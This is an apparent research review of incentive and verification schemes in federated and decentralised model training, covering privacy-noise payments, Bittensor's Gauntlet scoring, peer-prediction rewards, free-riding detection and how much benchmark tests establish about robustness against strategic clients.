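Pagoti and colleagues tested the scheme with three and ten clients, for 50 rounds on MNIST and 30 on CIFAR-10. With three clients on MNIST, all of them quit after round 10 at ε = 25 and after round 42 at ε = 17, but stayed for all 50 rounds at ε = 15. Each client in these runs had different classes of digits, so its accuracy dropped sharply once it stopped receiving the shared model. With ten clients, the drop was very slight.

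Clients stay longer if they take turns. On MNIST with ε = 20, all clients take part until the end when split into two groups of five, whereas without groups training collapses at round 28. Each client in a group loses privacy only once for every two rounds of improvement. In the invented example, a client would lose 4 in privacy per pair of rounds for improvements of 17, 9 and 5, so it would stay for six rounds. This assumes that the model improves as fast with half the clients in each round as with all of them.

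The baseline is SBTLF, an earlier scheme in which tokens rise linearly with ε and clients can save them. Under SBTLF, ten clients with budgets from 1 to 25 receive the model at different intervals, and their accuracies diverge. Under the new scheme with ε = 15, all ten receive every model and their accuracy curves coincide. But the experimenters set the budgets in both cases, so the comparison doesn't test whether clients would choose εₐ.

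The runs also do not measure when real clients would quit, because the quitting point depends on formulas for V and c that Pagoti and colleagues chose themselves and used unchanged for both datasets. The privacy budget that kept every client in training, ε = 15, gives very little formal protection, especially as clients send an update in every round.

The most serious weakness is that the server accepts whatever privacy budget a client claims. Pagoti and colleagues assume in their analysis that one client's noise level doesn't affect the model's value. Under that assumption, a client that claims ε = 15 but uses ε = 1 gets the same model and gives up less privacy, so lying is its best response. This contradicts their argument that clients won't lie because extra noise would make the model worse. Hong and Duan's charge avoids the weakness of relying on claimed budgets because it depends on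 the update the client actually sends.

Cryptography might make it possible to verify the noise. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes proofs that someone generated noise as promised, which don't reveal the noise. But the usual privacy mechanisms are awkward to express in such proofs.

### Whether updates reveal the motive

A server can sometimes estimate how much noise a client adds, especially over many rounds. *Enhancing Federated Survival Analysis through Peer-Driven Client Reputation in Healthcare* (2025) tests a system that gives clients reputation scores. At noise settings of 0.2 and 0.5, the scores of noisy clients fall significantly within the first rounds, but at 0.05 they fall slowly.

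A client that adds noise can also look like one with little data. Dorner and colleagues point out that adding a moderate amount of noise is like hiding a random part of one's data. In *Enforcing differential privacy in federated learning via long-term contribution incentives*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish clients that add excessive privacy noise from honest ones with little data. Both kinds of client perform badly early in training, but their performance differs in the long run. Using this difference to weight updates raised accuracy by 0.77% to 81.71% over existing methods.

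If a competitor and a client that wants privacy draw noise from the same distribution, no statistical test of their updates can identify which one wanted privacy.

A client that adds noise to protect its privacy needs to do so in every round, because every update can leak information about its data, while a saboteur may prefer to add noise only near the end of training. A client that sends updates without noise for 90% of training and then adds a lot is probably not protecting its data, since it has already exposed them. But a saboteur that expects the server to check for this pattern can add noise throughout.

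### What happens to clients that need privacy

Since the server can't tell why a client adds noise, it has to charge both kinds of client for the same noise. Suppose one of the four clients in the worked example has s = 0.8 instead of 0.5, and C is 1 for everyone. That client chooses a noise level of 1.77 and the others choose 1.37. After the equal refunds, it pays a net amount of about 0.46 and each of the others receives about 0.15. A hospital with sensitive records would in effect pay the other clients for the right to protect its patients. The token scheme is stricter, because a client that can't accept εₐ has to leave.

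Filtering out unusual updates instead of charging for them may not help such clients either. In *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that privacy noise can make honest updates about rare cases overlap with hostile ones, so that median aggregation suppresses the honest updates too. They trained a model across ten clients to detect network attacks, using median aggregation in every run. The F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and is at most 1, fell from 0.95 without privacy noise to 0.74 at ε = 1. At that noise level, the model detected 52.5% of the attacks in one rare class and only one of the five in the rarest.

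The model detected these two classes about as poorly when no client was hostile, so the privacy noise probably caused much of the damage. The experiment included no private runs that used the mean, so it can't show how much the median added to the damage. The learning rate also matters a great deal. The F1 score at ε = 1 was 0.007 when Tory and colleagues used a rate they hadn't adjusted for the noise.

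*Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023) gives a lower bound on the error of any method that estimates a mean with both local differential privacy and robustness to corrupted clients. One term of the bound is d/(ε²n), where d is the number of coordinates and n the number of clients. Halving ε quadruples this term, so keeping it constant would take four times as many clients.

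A server could instead pay clients for the privacy they give up. In *JSAM*, Xu, Zhang and Huang (2026) design payments that give clients a reason to report their privacy costs truthfully. The server selects the client with the lowest adjusted cost most often, selects those in the middle equally often, and excludes the most expensive ones. With ten clients, the cheapest might get 35% of the selections, the next six 10% each, the eighth 5%, and the last two none.

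In simulations with 100 clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this method raised test accuracy by up to 15% compared with methods that select clients in proportion to their data. Clients with strong privacy needs pay nothing, but the server may never use their data. If their data differ from everyone else's, the shared model will probably work worse for those clients.

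## A live network that pays strangers for updates

Clients on Bittensor earn real money and decide for themselves how to behave, whereas in the experiments so far, researchers decided how the dishonest clients would behave. Bittensor is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and it issues a tradable token called TAO. It is divided into subnets, each paying tokens for a different kind of work. Subnet 3, which the company Covenant AI ran until April 2026, paid for updates to language models. Anyone could join without applying or giving a name.

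*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, the incentive system the subnet used to train a model of 1.2 billion parameters. The clients train on public text and contribute computing power instead of private data, so this is not federated learning in the strict sense. As in federated learning, the server can't determine from an update how the client computed it. But because the text is public, the server can test each update on the text that the client should have used.

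### How a client earns its pay

Participants called validators do the server's checking. Bittensor combines the scores of several validators, but in this run the one with the most tokens at stake also decided whose updates went into the model. A round works like this:

1. Each client trains on text assigned to it, plus any other text it has time for. It uploads its update to a publicly readable folder during a short window at the end of the round.
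2. The validator picks about five clients at random and computes a loss score for each.
3. It ranks these clients by loss score and adjusts a long-term rating for each, much as chess players gain or lose rating points after a game.
4. It computes the loss score again on the client's assigned text. If the update helps more there than on random text, the client's running score moves towards 1. If it helps less, the running score moves towards −1.
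5. It runs cheap checks on a larger group of clients, for example whether the update arrived on time and in the right format. If a client fails, the validator multiplies its running score by 0.75.
6. It multiplies the rating by the running score to get a final score. It then subtracts the lowest final score from everyone's, squares the results and divides the reward in proportion to them.
7. It selects the 15 clients with the highest final scores, and everyone applies the average of their updates.

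The loss score in the second step is

L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D),

where L is the loss, θ the current model, Δ the client's update, D a random sample of text and β a small step size. If the loss is 3.000 before the step and 2.998 after it, the score is 0.002. Lidin and colleagues turn these scores into rankings because the same client can get very different scores in successive rounds, while the order of the clients is more stable.

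The cheap checks act quickly. After four failures in a row, a client has 32% of its running score left. (If the running score is negative, the multiplication raises it, which can't be intended.)

### Splitting computers among identities

Suppose three clients have final scores of 5, 3 and 2. Subtracting the lowest leaves 3, 1 and 0, and the squares are 9, 1 and 0. The first client gets 90% of the reward, the second 10% and the third nothing. Without squaring, the first two would get 75% and 25%.

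If the first client divides its computers among three identities with a shifted score of 1 each, they get 75% together instead of 90%. Without squaring, they would get 75% either way. Lidin and colleagues chose the square to encourage someone with ten GPUs (the chips that do the training) to produce one good update instead of ten mediocre ones.

This works if a client's shifted score is roughly proportional to its computing power, but ratings come from rankings and may not be proportional to it. If each of the three identities kept a score of 2, together they would get 12/13, or 92%. In general, splitting into k identities increases the client's total share if each identity keeps more than 1/√k of the original score, which is 58% for three identities.

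Subtracting the lowest score creates another loophole. The client with a final score of 2 gets nothing, but if it registers a second identity that scores 0, the shifted scores become 5, 3, 2 and 0, and it gets 4/38, or 11%. In a large network some clients usually have very low scores already, so adding another would change little.

### The cheating the designers expected

Because the folders are public, a client can download someone else's update and upload it as its own. It has to do this within the short upload window, because the validator ignores anything that arrives outside it. A copied update also helps no more on the copier's assigned text than on random text, so the copier's running score stays around zero.

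But this test only checks which text the update helps more on, not by how much. A copier could average several other clients' updates and add a little training on its own text to pass the test. The average would probably get a better loss score than any one of those updates. Lidin and colleagues don't report trying this mixture. Whether it is practical depends on the length of the upload window.

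The same test is meant to stop a client from uploading one update under several names, because each name is assigned its own text. But clients can train on other text too, so someone with three identities could train a single update on all three assigned portions and upload it three times. Each identity would keep the full shifted score of 3, and together they would get 27/28 of the reward, or 96%, against 90% for a single identity. Squaring the scores deters people from dividing their work, but not from submitting the same work repeatedly. The validator could compare uploads directly to find duplicates, though small alterations would make them harder to spot. Each portion would also be a smaller share of the training text, so the cheat would pass the test less reliably.

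Oversized updates are easier to deal with, because the system scales every update to the same length before averaging and then uses only the sign of each coordinate of the average. Suppose three clients send (0.3, 0.4), (0.6, 0.8) and (−300, 400). The plain average has the signs (−, +), because the third update outweighs the others. After scaling to length 1, the updates are (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the average has the signs (+, +). Multiplying an update by a positive factor, which Chakarov and colleagues try to discourage with a charge, therefore has no effect in this system. The scaling also removes differences in length between honest updates, but these should be small when all clients draw their text from the same source.

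A client can also miss an update and continue from an old model. To detect this, the validator asks each client for two parameters from each block of its model. The validator compares them with its own and divides the average difference by the learning rate. Every round moves each parameter up or down by exactly the learning rate, so the result is a rough count of missed rounds. The client fails the check if this count exceeds 3. In a small simulation by Lidin and colleagues, a client three rounds behind also fell quickly in the rating, while one that trained on twice as much text as the others rose.

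### What pure noise would earn

A client that sends random numbers should earn little. A small random step hardly changes the loss on average, so the client ranks below clients that trained and gets a low rating. On average, the step also helps no more on the assigned text than on random text, so the client's running score stays near zero. Its final score is the product of the rating and the running score.

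The noise sender may still earn something, because the lowest score is subtracted from every client's score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest clients have a final score of 20, the noise sender has 0 and the worst client has −5. The shifted scores are 25, 5 and 0. The noise sender then gets a twenty-fifth of what an honest client gets.

Mixing noise into a genuine update also reduces the sender's pay, because it makes the update less useful. A charge for distance from the average would also penalise a client whose update is unusual but helpful, whereas Gauntlet would pay that client well. The scaling also limits the damage. If the noise is at right angles to the genuine update and three times as long, scaling their sum to length 1 leaves a genuine part of length 0.32. In the mean-estimation game, by contrast, more noise always did more harm.

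But the validator tests only about five updates per round and averages 15, so most of the updates that enter the model are untested. With 25 clients, each has a one in five chance of being tested in any round. A saboteur with a high rating could then send harmful updates for five rounds with a 33% chance of never being tested. It would lose income once the validator detected the harm, but that would deter only a client motivated by money.

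### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

The training run lasted 20,000 rounds. Learn Bittensor's page about the subnet, *τemplar*, lists 84-second rounds and about 200 GPUs. Clients received a script that processed about 400,000 tokens (word fragments) per round, but they were free to improve it. According to Learn Bittensor, those who used it unchanged did too badly to stay registered.

Lidin and colleagues compared the resulting model, Templar-1B, with one they trained centrally for the same number of steps using AdamW, a standard training algorithm. The last three columns show percentage scores on tests of common sense and school science.

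| | Tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B | 100–200 billion (estimated) | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| AdamW | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |

The two models are about equally good, so any cheating didn't ruin the training. It could still have done harm that extra text made up for, since the strangers may have processed up to 80 billion more tokens than the central run. The operators didn't measure this harm, which would have required training the same model with the same compression and amount of text, using only clients they knew to be honest. They write that scaling the updates greatly reduced the influence of faulty and hostile clients, but give no figures.

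In the first half of the run, Templar-1B improved faster than the central model. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that the payments led clients to process more text or tune their training for immediate gains. Tuning for immediate gains could be a weakness, because the loss score only measures an update's immediate effect, and the update that lowers the loss most now may not lead to the best final model. Templar-1B's lead had disappeared by the end of the run, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove that clients tuned their training this way.

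### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger run, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Registration was open, but each client needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre GPUs, which greatly limited who could take part. Clients took 30 local steps per round, as in FedAvg, whereas the earlier run was closer to FedSGD.

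The scoring now also gives a negative score to a client whose update helps more on random text than on its assigned text. This may matter less than it seems, since the running score could already fall below zero after several such results. The assigned portions of text can also overlap, which makes copying harder to detect. The system now scales updates relative to their median length, so that a single huge update can't dominate the average.

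On average, 24.4 clients sent updates each round, and 16.9 of those updates went into the model. Each round had room for 20, so about three places stayed empty, although usually more than enough clients sent updates to fill them. The checks therefore probably rejected some updates even when there was room. Lidin and colleagues don't say how many rejected updates were dishonest and how many were just late, faulty or poor.

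At least 70 unique identities contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can pass from one participant to another. But one participant can also hold several identities, so there may have been fewer than 70 participants.

The next table compares the model with two that other developers trained in ordinary data centres.

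| Accuracy, % | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B was trained on less text than K2 or LLaMA-2-70B, and it beats K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so the table can't show how much open participation lowered Covenant-72B's scores. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, thought people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but found it a bit old-fashioned by 2026 (Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*).

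The rules also changed during the run, so it doesn't test a single set. Covenant AI writes in *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report, that it revised the rewards because clients kept falling out of step or sending updates at the wrong time. The operators caused some of these problems, because the validator sometimes ran out of memory and clients then lost track of the current model. The token count is also an estimate, because Covenant AI can't measure exactly how much text clients process.

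### Cheating in practice

The clearest known attack on subnet 3 happened on Christmas Day, probably in 2024. According to Learn Bittensor, someone found that updates with very large values could disrupt the whole subnet, and the developers spent 48 hours fixing it. A theory of self-interested clients wouldn't necessarily have predicted this attack, because it isn't clear what the attacker gained. Research on Byzantine clients assumes this kind of behaviour, and scaling the updates is a standard kind of defence against it.

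Learn Bittensor also describes clients that copy others' updates, and clients that work hard until they have a good score, then switch off their machines. It gives no numbers for either. Even the operators could count only the cheaters they caught, since a copier that passes the test looks like an honest client.

Validators can cheat as well. They are supposed to test updates independently, but they publish their scores, so a validator can skip the testing and copy the others' scores. Learn Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, last updated in August 2026, recommends a feature called Commit Reveal, which keeps scores secret for a while. By the time a copier sees them, they may be out of date.

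*Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analyses nearly two years of data from all active Bittensor subnets and finds that a participant's token stake strongly predicts its earnings, while its performance has only a weak effect. The analysis pools subnets with very different tasks and scoring rules, so it doesn't show that Gauntlet paid badly for good updates.

### After the large run

When Covenant-72B was finished, the subnet stopped paying for updates and held a contest for the most efficient training code. According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, the best entry received 5% of the clients' usual rewards, still about $5,000 a day. The subnet destroyed the rest, or all of the rewards if the operators detected any gaming.

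On 9 April 2026 Covenant AI announced it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves, who also co-wrote the Gauntlet paper, of controlling the network while presenting it as decentralised. As The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports, Dare said Steeves had cut off the company's token rewards and sold tokens to put pressure on it. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours.

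Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend rewards. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he says that he sold some of his holdings in the company's subnets because they weren't running and were destroying nearly all their rewards. He added that this affected the rewards only as any other sale would. If so, a client's income depends on trading as well as on its score, because Gauntlet determines each client's share of the subnet's rewards, but traders influence how many tokens the subnet receives and what they are worth.

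Four days after the exit, Steeves rebuilt subnet 3 under the name Teutonic, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer*. Clients now submit whole models instead of updates. The model with the lowest loss on 10,000 samples earns all the rewards until another beats it. Teutonic has published benchmark results for its first model, with a note that nobody has independently reproduced them yet.

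Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) write in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that a similar rule used earlier on Bittensor's subnet 9, which paid only the winner, encouraged clients to hoard models. For example, suppose the leading client has published a model with a loss of 2.50 and privately has one with a loss of 2.45. As long as no rival gets below 2.50, publishing the better model earns the client nothing extra and lets its rivals build on that model.

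Quinque and colleagues instead propose paying each client in proportion to the number of training steps it completes. A validator picks a client at random, repeats part of its training and checks that the results match. The client doesn't know when it is being checked. A client that submitted noise would fail the check, and one that held back work would only reduce its own pay. But because the validator must be able to reproduce the work, clients can't invent better ways to train, something Gauntlet was designed to encourage.

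## Testing a list of manipulations or an optimised one

Unlike Bittensor's operators, researchers who control the clients can test whether dishonesty is profitable before anyone tries it. They can write a list of manipulations and measure what each one earns, or let an optimiser search for the most profitable one. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) tests a payment rule against a list. *StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026) lets a simulated attacker and a simulated server adjust to each other.

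### Free-riding

Several manipulations on the list are forms of free-riding, in which a client collects the shared model or a payment without training. Lin, Du and Liu (2019) were the first to study this, in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*. A free-rider may lack suitable data, want to keep its data private, or want to save computing power. Unlike a saboteur, it usually wants the shared model to be good because it hopes to use it.

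*Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) distinguishes between plain and disguised free-riding. In plain free-riding, the client returns the model unchanged, which the server can easily notice. In disguised free-riding, the client adds noise so that the model looks trained. Clients may therefore add noise to hide missing work, as well as to harm rivals or protect their privacy.

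Free-riders mostly slow training. Suppose a parameter is at 10, the honest clients all return 8, and free-riders with half the declared data return the current value unchanged. The average is 9. If the honest clients keep returning 8, the next averages are 8.5 and 8.25, so the model still approaches 8. Fraboni and colleagues prove, for losses that are roughly quadratic, that the model converges on average to the one the honest clients would have trained alone. If free-riders add noise to disguise themselves, the result is more variable. In Fraboni and colleagues' experiments with five honest clients, five free-riders slowed training slightly. With 45 free-riders, the training loss did not converge in a reasonable number of rounds, although the test accuracy was similar.

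Lin and colleagues also describe a free-rider that submits the latest change in the shared model as its own update. This change is the average of everyone's updates from the previous round, so it looks plausible, and the free-rider can produce it without training.

### Paying for matching signs

Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement (KFCA) is a form of peer prediction that looks only at whether each number in an update is positive or negative. It needs no test data. A client's reward is

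share of coordinates where its sign matches a peer's − share of matches expected by chance.

To estimate the matches that occur by chance, the server compares the client's sign at one coordinate with the peer's sign at a different one. It uses separate sets of coordinates for the two terms and averages the result over several peers.

Suppose an update has eight coordinates. The server uses coordinates 1–4 for the first term. For the second term, it compares the client's signs at 5–6 with the peer's signs at 7–8. The peer's signs are + − + − at 1–4 and + − at 7–8.

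| Client | Signs 1–4 | Signs 5–6 | Matches at 1–4 | Chance matches | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | + − + + | + − | 3/4 | 2/4 | 0.25 |
| Random noise | + + − − | − + | 2/4 | 2/4 | 0 |
| Honest, then all signs flipped | − + − − | − + | 1/4 | 2/4 | −0.25 |
| Always positive | + + + + | + + | 2/4 | 2/4 | 0 |

With so few coordinates, a client that sends noise could easily be lucky, since it would match the peer on at least three of the first four in 5 of 16 cases. With a million independent coordinates, luck typically changes the reward by less than 0.001.

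Subtracting the chance matches prevents a client from profiting by always sending the more common sign. If 90% of the peer's signs were positive, a client that always sent a positive sign would match 90% of them, but the same 90% would be subtracted as chance matches.

KFCA modifies an earlier rule called Correlated Agreement, which paid for any pattern linking two clients' reports, so a client that flipped all its signs still received full pay. KFCA pays only for matching reports. If all clients flipped their signs, they would still earn as much as honest clients, but a client gains nothing by flipping as long as fewer than half of them do it.

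### The tests on language models

Witt and colleagues tested KFCA on four language models with seven or eight billion parameters, which clients fine-tuned for general text, finance, medicine and programming. Each client trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the original model stayed fixed. Two of the 10 or 20 clients took part in each of the ten rounds. The tests compared each manipulated update with an honest client's update from the same round.

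| What the client sends | Reward |
|---|---|
| Honest update | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Its own update from two to five rounds earlier | Less than honesty, falling with age |
| Its first update, in every round | Less than any of these older updates |
| Honest values for 75%, 50% or 25% of coordinates, random values for the rest | About 50%, 25% or 0% of the honest reward |
| Zeros | About 0 |
| Random noise with the variance of an honest update | About 0 |
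| Honest update with all signs flipped | −0.37 to −0.46 |

Honesty earns the most in all four domains, but two results don't match the payment formula. Flipping every sign turns each match into a mismatch, so against the same peer the reward should be exactly the negative of the honest one, yet the two ranges don't mirror each other. A client that is honest on 75% of coordinates should get about 75% of the honest reward, because the random signs add nothing on average, but it doesn't. Witt and colleagues explain neither difference. The ranking stays the same either way, but partial honesty may earn more than these tests indicate.

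### Manipulations that are not on the list

Witt and colleagues write that no attack strategy earns more than honest reporting, "eliminating rational incentives for strategic manipulation". The tests show this only for the manipulations in the table. There is also a proof, but it assumes that the client trains and then converts its signs by a fixed rule. With two signs, there are only four such rules: keep them, flip them, always send a positive sign or always send a negative one. Choosing among these rules at random doesn't earn more than honest reporting either.

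A client can also use information from outside its own training. Suppose each coordinate has a correct sign, positive and negative are equally common, and clients make independent mistakes. If the client's signs are correct with probability p and the peer's with probability q, the client's expected reward is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1)/2.

Two honest clients whose signs are 80% correct each get 0.18. A client that could send signs 95% correct would get 0.27. Honesty is therefore not the best response if the client can find better signs than its own training produces.

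The average of many clients' updates could provide them, because individual mistakes partly cancel. A client can see the previous round's average in the latest change to the shared model. Submitting this change is the free-riding method that Lin and colleagues described in 2019, which the KFCA tests did not include. In the example, it would beat an honest update if more than 80% of the old average's signs were still correct. That may not have been true in the language-model runs, where older updates earned less and each average included only two clients. It is more likely with hundreds of clients per round and slow, steady training.

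The payment also doesn't depend on the size of an update, although the server averages the full updates. If a client multiplies its update by ten, all the signs stay the same and so does its pay. A client with unusual data could then pull the shared model towards those data without losing any pay. The server could prevent this by scaling all updates to the same length before averaging them, as Gauntlet does.

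The rewards in the table also exclude the cost of training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training costs $5 per round, an honest update has a reward of 0.30 and an old update has a reward of 0.15. If the server pays $20 per unit of reward, the honest client keeps $1, while a client that skips training and resends an old update keeps $3. The honest client keeps more only if the server pays above about $33 per unit. If sending zeros were the only alternative, $17 would be enough.

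Honest work is harder to reward when clients have different data. The clients in the language-model tests had similar data, which makes them agree more often. In a test on MNIST, where five clients had very different mixtures of digits, the reward for honest work fell to 0.039. To cover a training cost of $5, the server would have to pay $128 per unit of reward. Witt and colleagues acknowledge that the reward falls to zero if two clients train on entirely different classes.

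### Free-riders that start out honest

A list of manipulations can also leave out clients that change their behaviour over time. In *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, Nakamura (2026) examines WEF-Defense, a detector that counts how often each weight in one layer changes strongly during local training. It adds up the counts from all rounds and flags clients whose totals look unusual. Its designers had in mind clients that never train.

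Nakamura had 30% of clients train honestly for two rounds and then submit fake updates. On MNIST, the detector's average F1 score was at most 0.41 against each of four kinds of fake update. Counts from the honest rounds can hide a client's later free-riding. Using only the current round's counts raised the score in most cases, but it stayed below 0.2 when free-riders submitted the latest change in the shared model.

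Nakamura's own detector calculates what such a copied change would look like and compares clients' reports with it. Its average F1 score is at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings. The tests cover five kinds of fake update, including one that Nakamura designed to be harder to detect. This makes them stronger than the original test, but a free-rider could still use a kind of fake update that they don't cover.

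### An attacker and a server that adjust to each other

StratFL is a defence against an attacker that controls some of the clients and wants to damage the shared model without being noticed. In each round, the attacker chooses a number between 0 and 1. At 0, its clients send their true gradients. At 1, they send the gradients with the sign reversed, and at 0.5 they send zero, which amounts to free-riding. The server chooses how much weight to give each client.

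The server wants the lowest expected loss on a private set of test images. The attacker wants to maximise

loss of the shared model − λ × total weight withheld from its clients,

where λ is the importance it attaches to staying hidden. If the server gives three compromised clients weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, it withholds 1.5 in total.

Neither side can see the other's choice, so each estimates it from the models' losses over the last five rounds. Each side then calculates the direction in which a small change to its own choice would help and takes one step that way, staying within the permitted range. Twarakavi and Nadendla call the results best responses, but a single step towards a best response may end far from it.

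In the experiments, the attacker starts at 0.5 and has 50 rounds with a step-size factor of 0.01. It can reach 1 only if the slope of its objective averages at least 1. With an average slope of 0.2, it would end at 0.6, and its clients would then send reversed gradients at a fifth of full strength. Twarakavi and Nadendla don't report where the attacker ended up.

Another approximation concerns the server's reaction. To choose well, the attacker has to know how much weight its clients would lose if they became more harmful. This is hard to calculate because the server is solving its own optimisation problem. Twarakavi and Nadendla therefore replace the weight with an estimate based on the difference between the shared model's loss and the client's. If the shared model's loss is 0.40 and the client's is 0.60, the attacker estimates a 45% chance that the server used the client, even if the server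 gave it no weight at all. Such an error can lead the attacker to choose an action that is bad for its own objective.

The attacker may even have been better off honest. In the experiments λ is 1, so if the server fully excludes three compromised clients, the attacker's objective falls by 3. With the usual cross-entropy loss, turning a perfect classifier into one that guesses among ten classes raises the loss by only 2.3. To gain more than it lost through exclusion, the attacker would have to make the model confidently wrong. Twarakavi and Nadendla report the model's accuracy but not the attacker's objective, so the experiments don't show whether the attacker benefited from dishonesty.

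### What StratFL achieved

The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten clients and between one and nine of them compromised. Twarakavi and Nadendla compared StratFL with six other methods:

- Plain FedAvg.
- The coordinate-wise median.
- The trimmed mean, which drops the extreme values of each coordinate before averaging.
- Krum, which looks for an update close to many others.
- FLTrust, which compares updates with one that the server computes from its own data.
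- FLANDERS, which looks for unusual changes over time.

On MNIST, all methods are about 99% accurate with up to four compromised clients. With five, the median and the trimmed mean fall to 10%, which is no better than guessing. StratFL stays above 99% with seven compromised clients, declines with eight and falls to 10% with nine. Only FLTrust still works when nearly all clients are compromised. On CIFAR-10, every method loses accuracy as more clients are compromised, but StratFL loses the least with up to five. Twarakavi and Nadendla report an overall improvement of 10% for StratFL.

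The good results for plain averaging on MNIST show how restricted the attacker is. If ten clients have similar gradients and four of them flip the sign of theirs, the average still points in the right direction, with a fifth of its normal length. An attacker that could send any vector would need only one client to control the average.

StratFL also needs labelled data on the server. Twarakavi and Nadendla consider FLTrust's training on the server unrealistic for most applications, but their own server uses 1,000 labelled images to judge the clients. The published formula for the server's suspicion is also wrong, because it makes suspicion rise when a client's model has a *lower* loss. The code presumably does the opposite, since the method would otherwise favour the attacker.

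### How much an optimiser can miss

If a test finds a manipulation that gains a client 0.1, the best manipulation gains at least 0.1. The result is therefore a lower bound on the maximum gain, whether the manipulation came from a list or an optimiser. An optimiser can try many more actions and so raise the bound, but it may still stop well below the maximum.

Research on auctions suggests how large the gap can be. Some researchers train neural networks to run auctions, then use gradient search to estimate how much a bidder could gain by lying about what the items are worth to it. In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) also computed the maximum gain for small auctions, using a method that checks all possible bids. On average, gradient search found between 53% and 84% of that maximum.

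The search settings can matter even more. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) examined auctions with three bidders and ten items. For one network, the measured gain from lying rose from 0.005 to 0.144 when the search used the settings from another network's evaluation, even though the auction was the same.

Different search methods also have different weaknesses. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a program to exploit fixed strategies in two-player poker and compared it with a simpler search based on a poker rule of thumb. The table shows how much of the maximum gain each method found.

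| Opponent | Trained program | Simpler search |
|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 69% | 99% |
| Plays at random | 99% | 65% |

It therefore makes sense to use several methods and keep the largest gain. An optimiser can start from each manipulation on a list. If the researchers keep the best result from the whole search, including the starting points, it will be at least as good as the best manipulation on the list. For KFCA, one starting point should be the latest change in the shared model.

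When there is only one number to choose, an optimiser may be unnecessary. Twarakavi and Nadendla could test 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, much as Dorner and colleagues did with noise levels. These eleven tests would show roughly which constant action is best for the attacker, without any estimate of the server's reaction. But if the attacker can choose any of these values in each of 50 rounds, there are about 10⁵² possible sequences, too many to search sensibly without an optimiser.

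Training results also vary by chance, so the largest of many measured gains may exceed the true gain from that manipulation. Researchers can get a reliable lower bound by repeating the manipulation in new runs and using only those results. An upper bound requires a proof or an exhaustive check like the one by Curry and colleagues.

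## What benchmark results establish about robustness

Suppose researchers charge clients for noisy updates, try several noise levels for one client, and find that the client earns the most by being honest. Calling the system robust could then mean any of five claims, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| One noise level earned more than another in these runs | The recorded rewards |
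| It was the best of the levels tried | Enough runs to tell it apart from each of the others |
| It is the best action in the client's action space | A proof or an exhaustive search that covers every permitted action |
| Honesty is an equilibrium | The same evidence for every client, with all the others honest |
| The system withstands clients whose aims differ from the assumed reward | A limit on the damage that holds whatever clients want |

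Each claim can be true while the next is false. One noise level can beat another by luck. The best noise level tested can do worse than an untested level or a different strategy, such as reversing the gradient. Honesty can be best for the tested client but not for a larger one. With the payments used on FEMNIST, for example, a client with more than half the data in its round earns money by adding noise. Even if honesty is an equilibrium among clients that care about accuracy and money, a client that wants to ruin the model may be willing to pay the charge.

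### How many runs it takes to rank two noise levels

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so the same noise level gives a different reward in every run. Suppose the mean rewards of two noise levels differ by 0.004, and each mean comes from ten runs and has a standard error of 0.003. The standard error of the difference is √(0.003² + 0.003²) = 0.0042. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.004 to 0.012, so ten runs per level aren't enough to tell which level gives the higher mean reward.

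It takes about 45 runs at each level to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.002, so that a difference of 0.004 equals two standard errors. If the true difference is 0.004, the measured difference will still be below two standard errors about half the time with 45 runs at each level, and about one time in five with 90.

The comparison needs fewer runs if both noise levels use the same random choices, so that a lucky order of the data raises the reward at both. If this gives the paired rewards a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.0042 to 0.0019, and ten runs at each level are enough.

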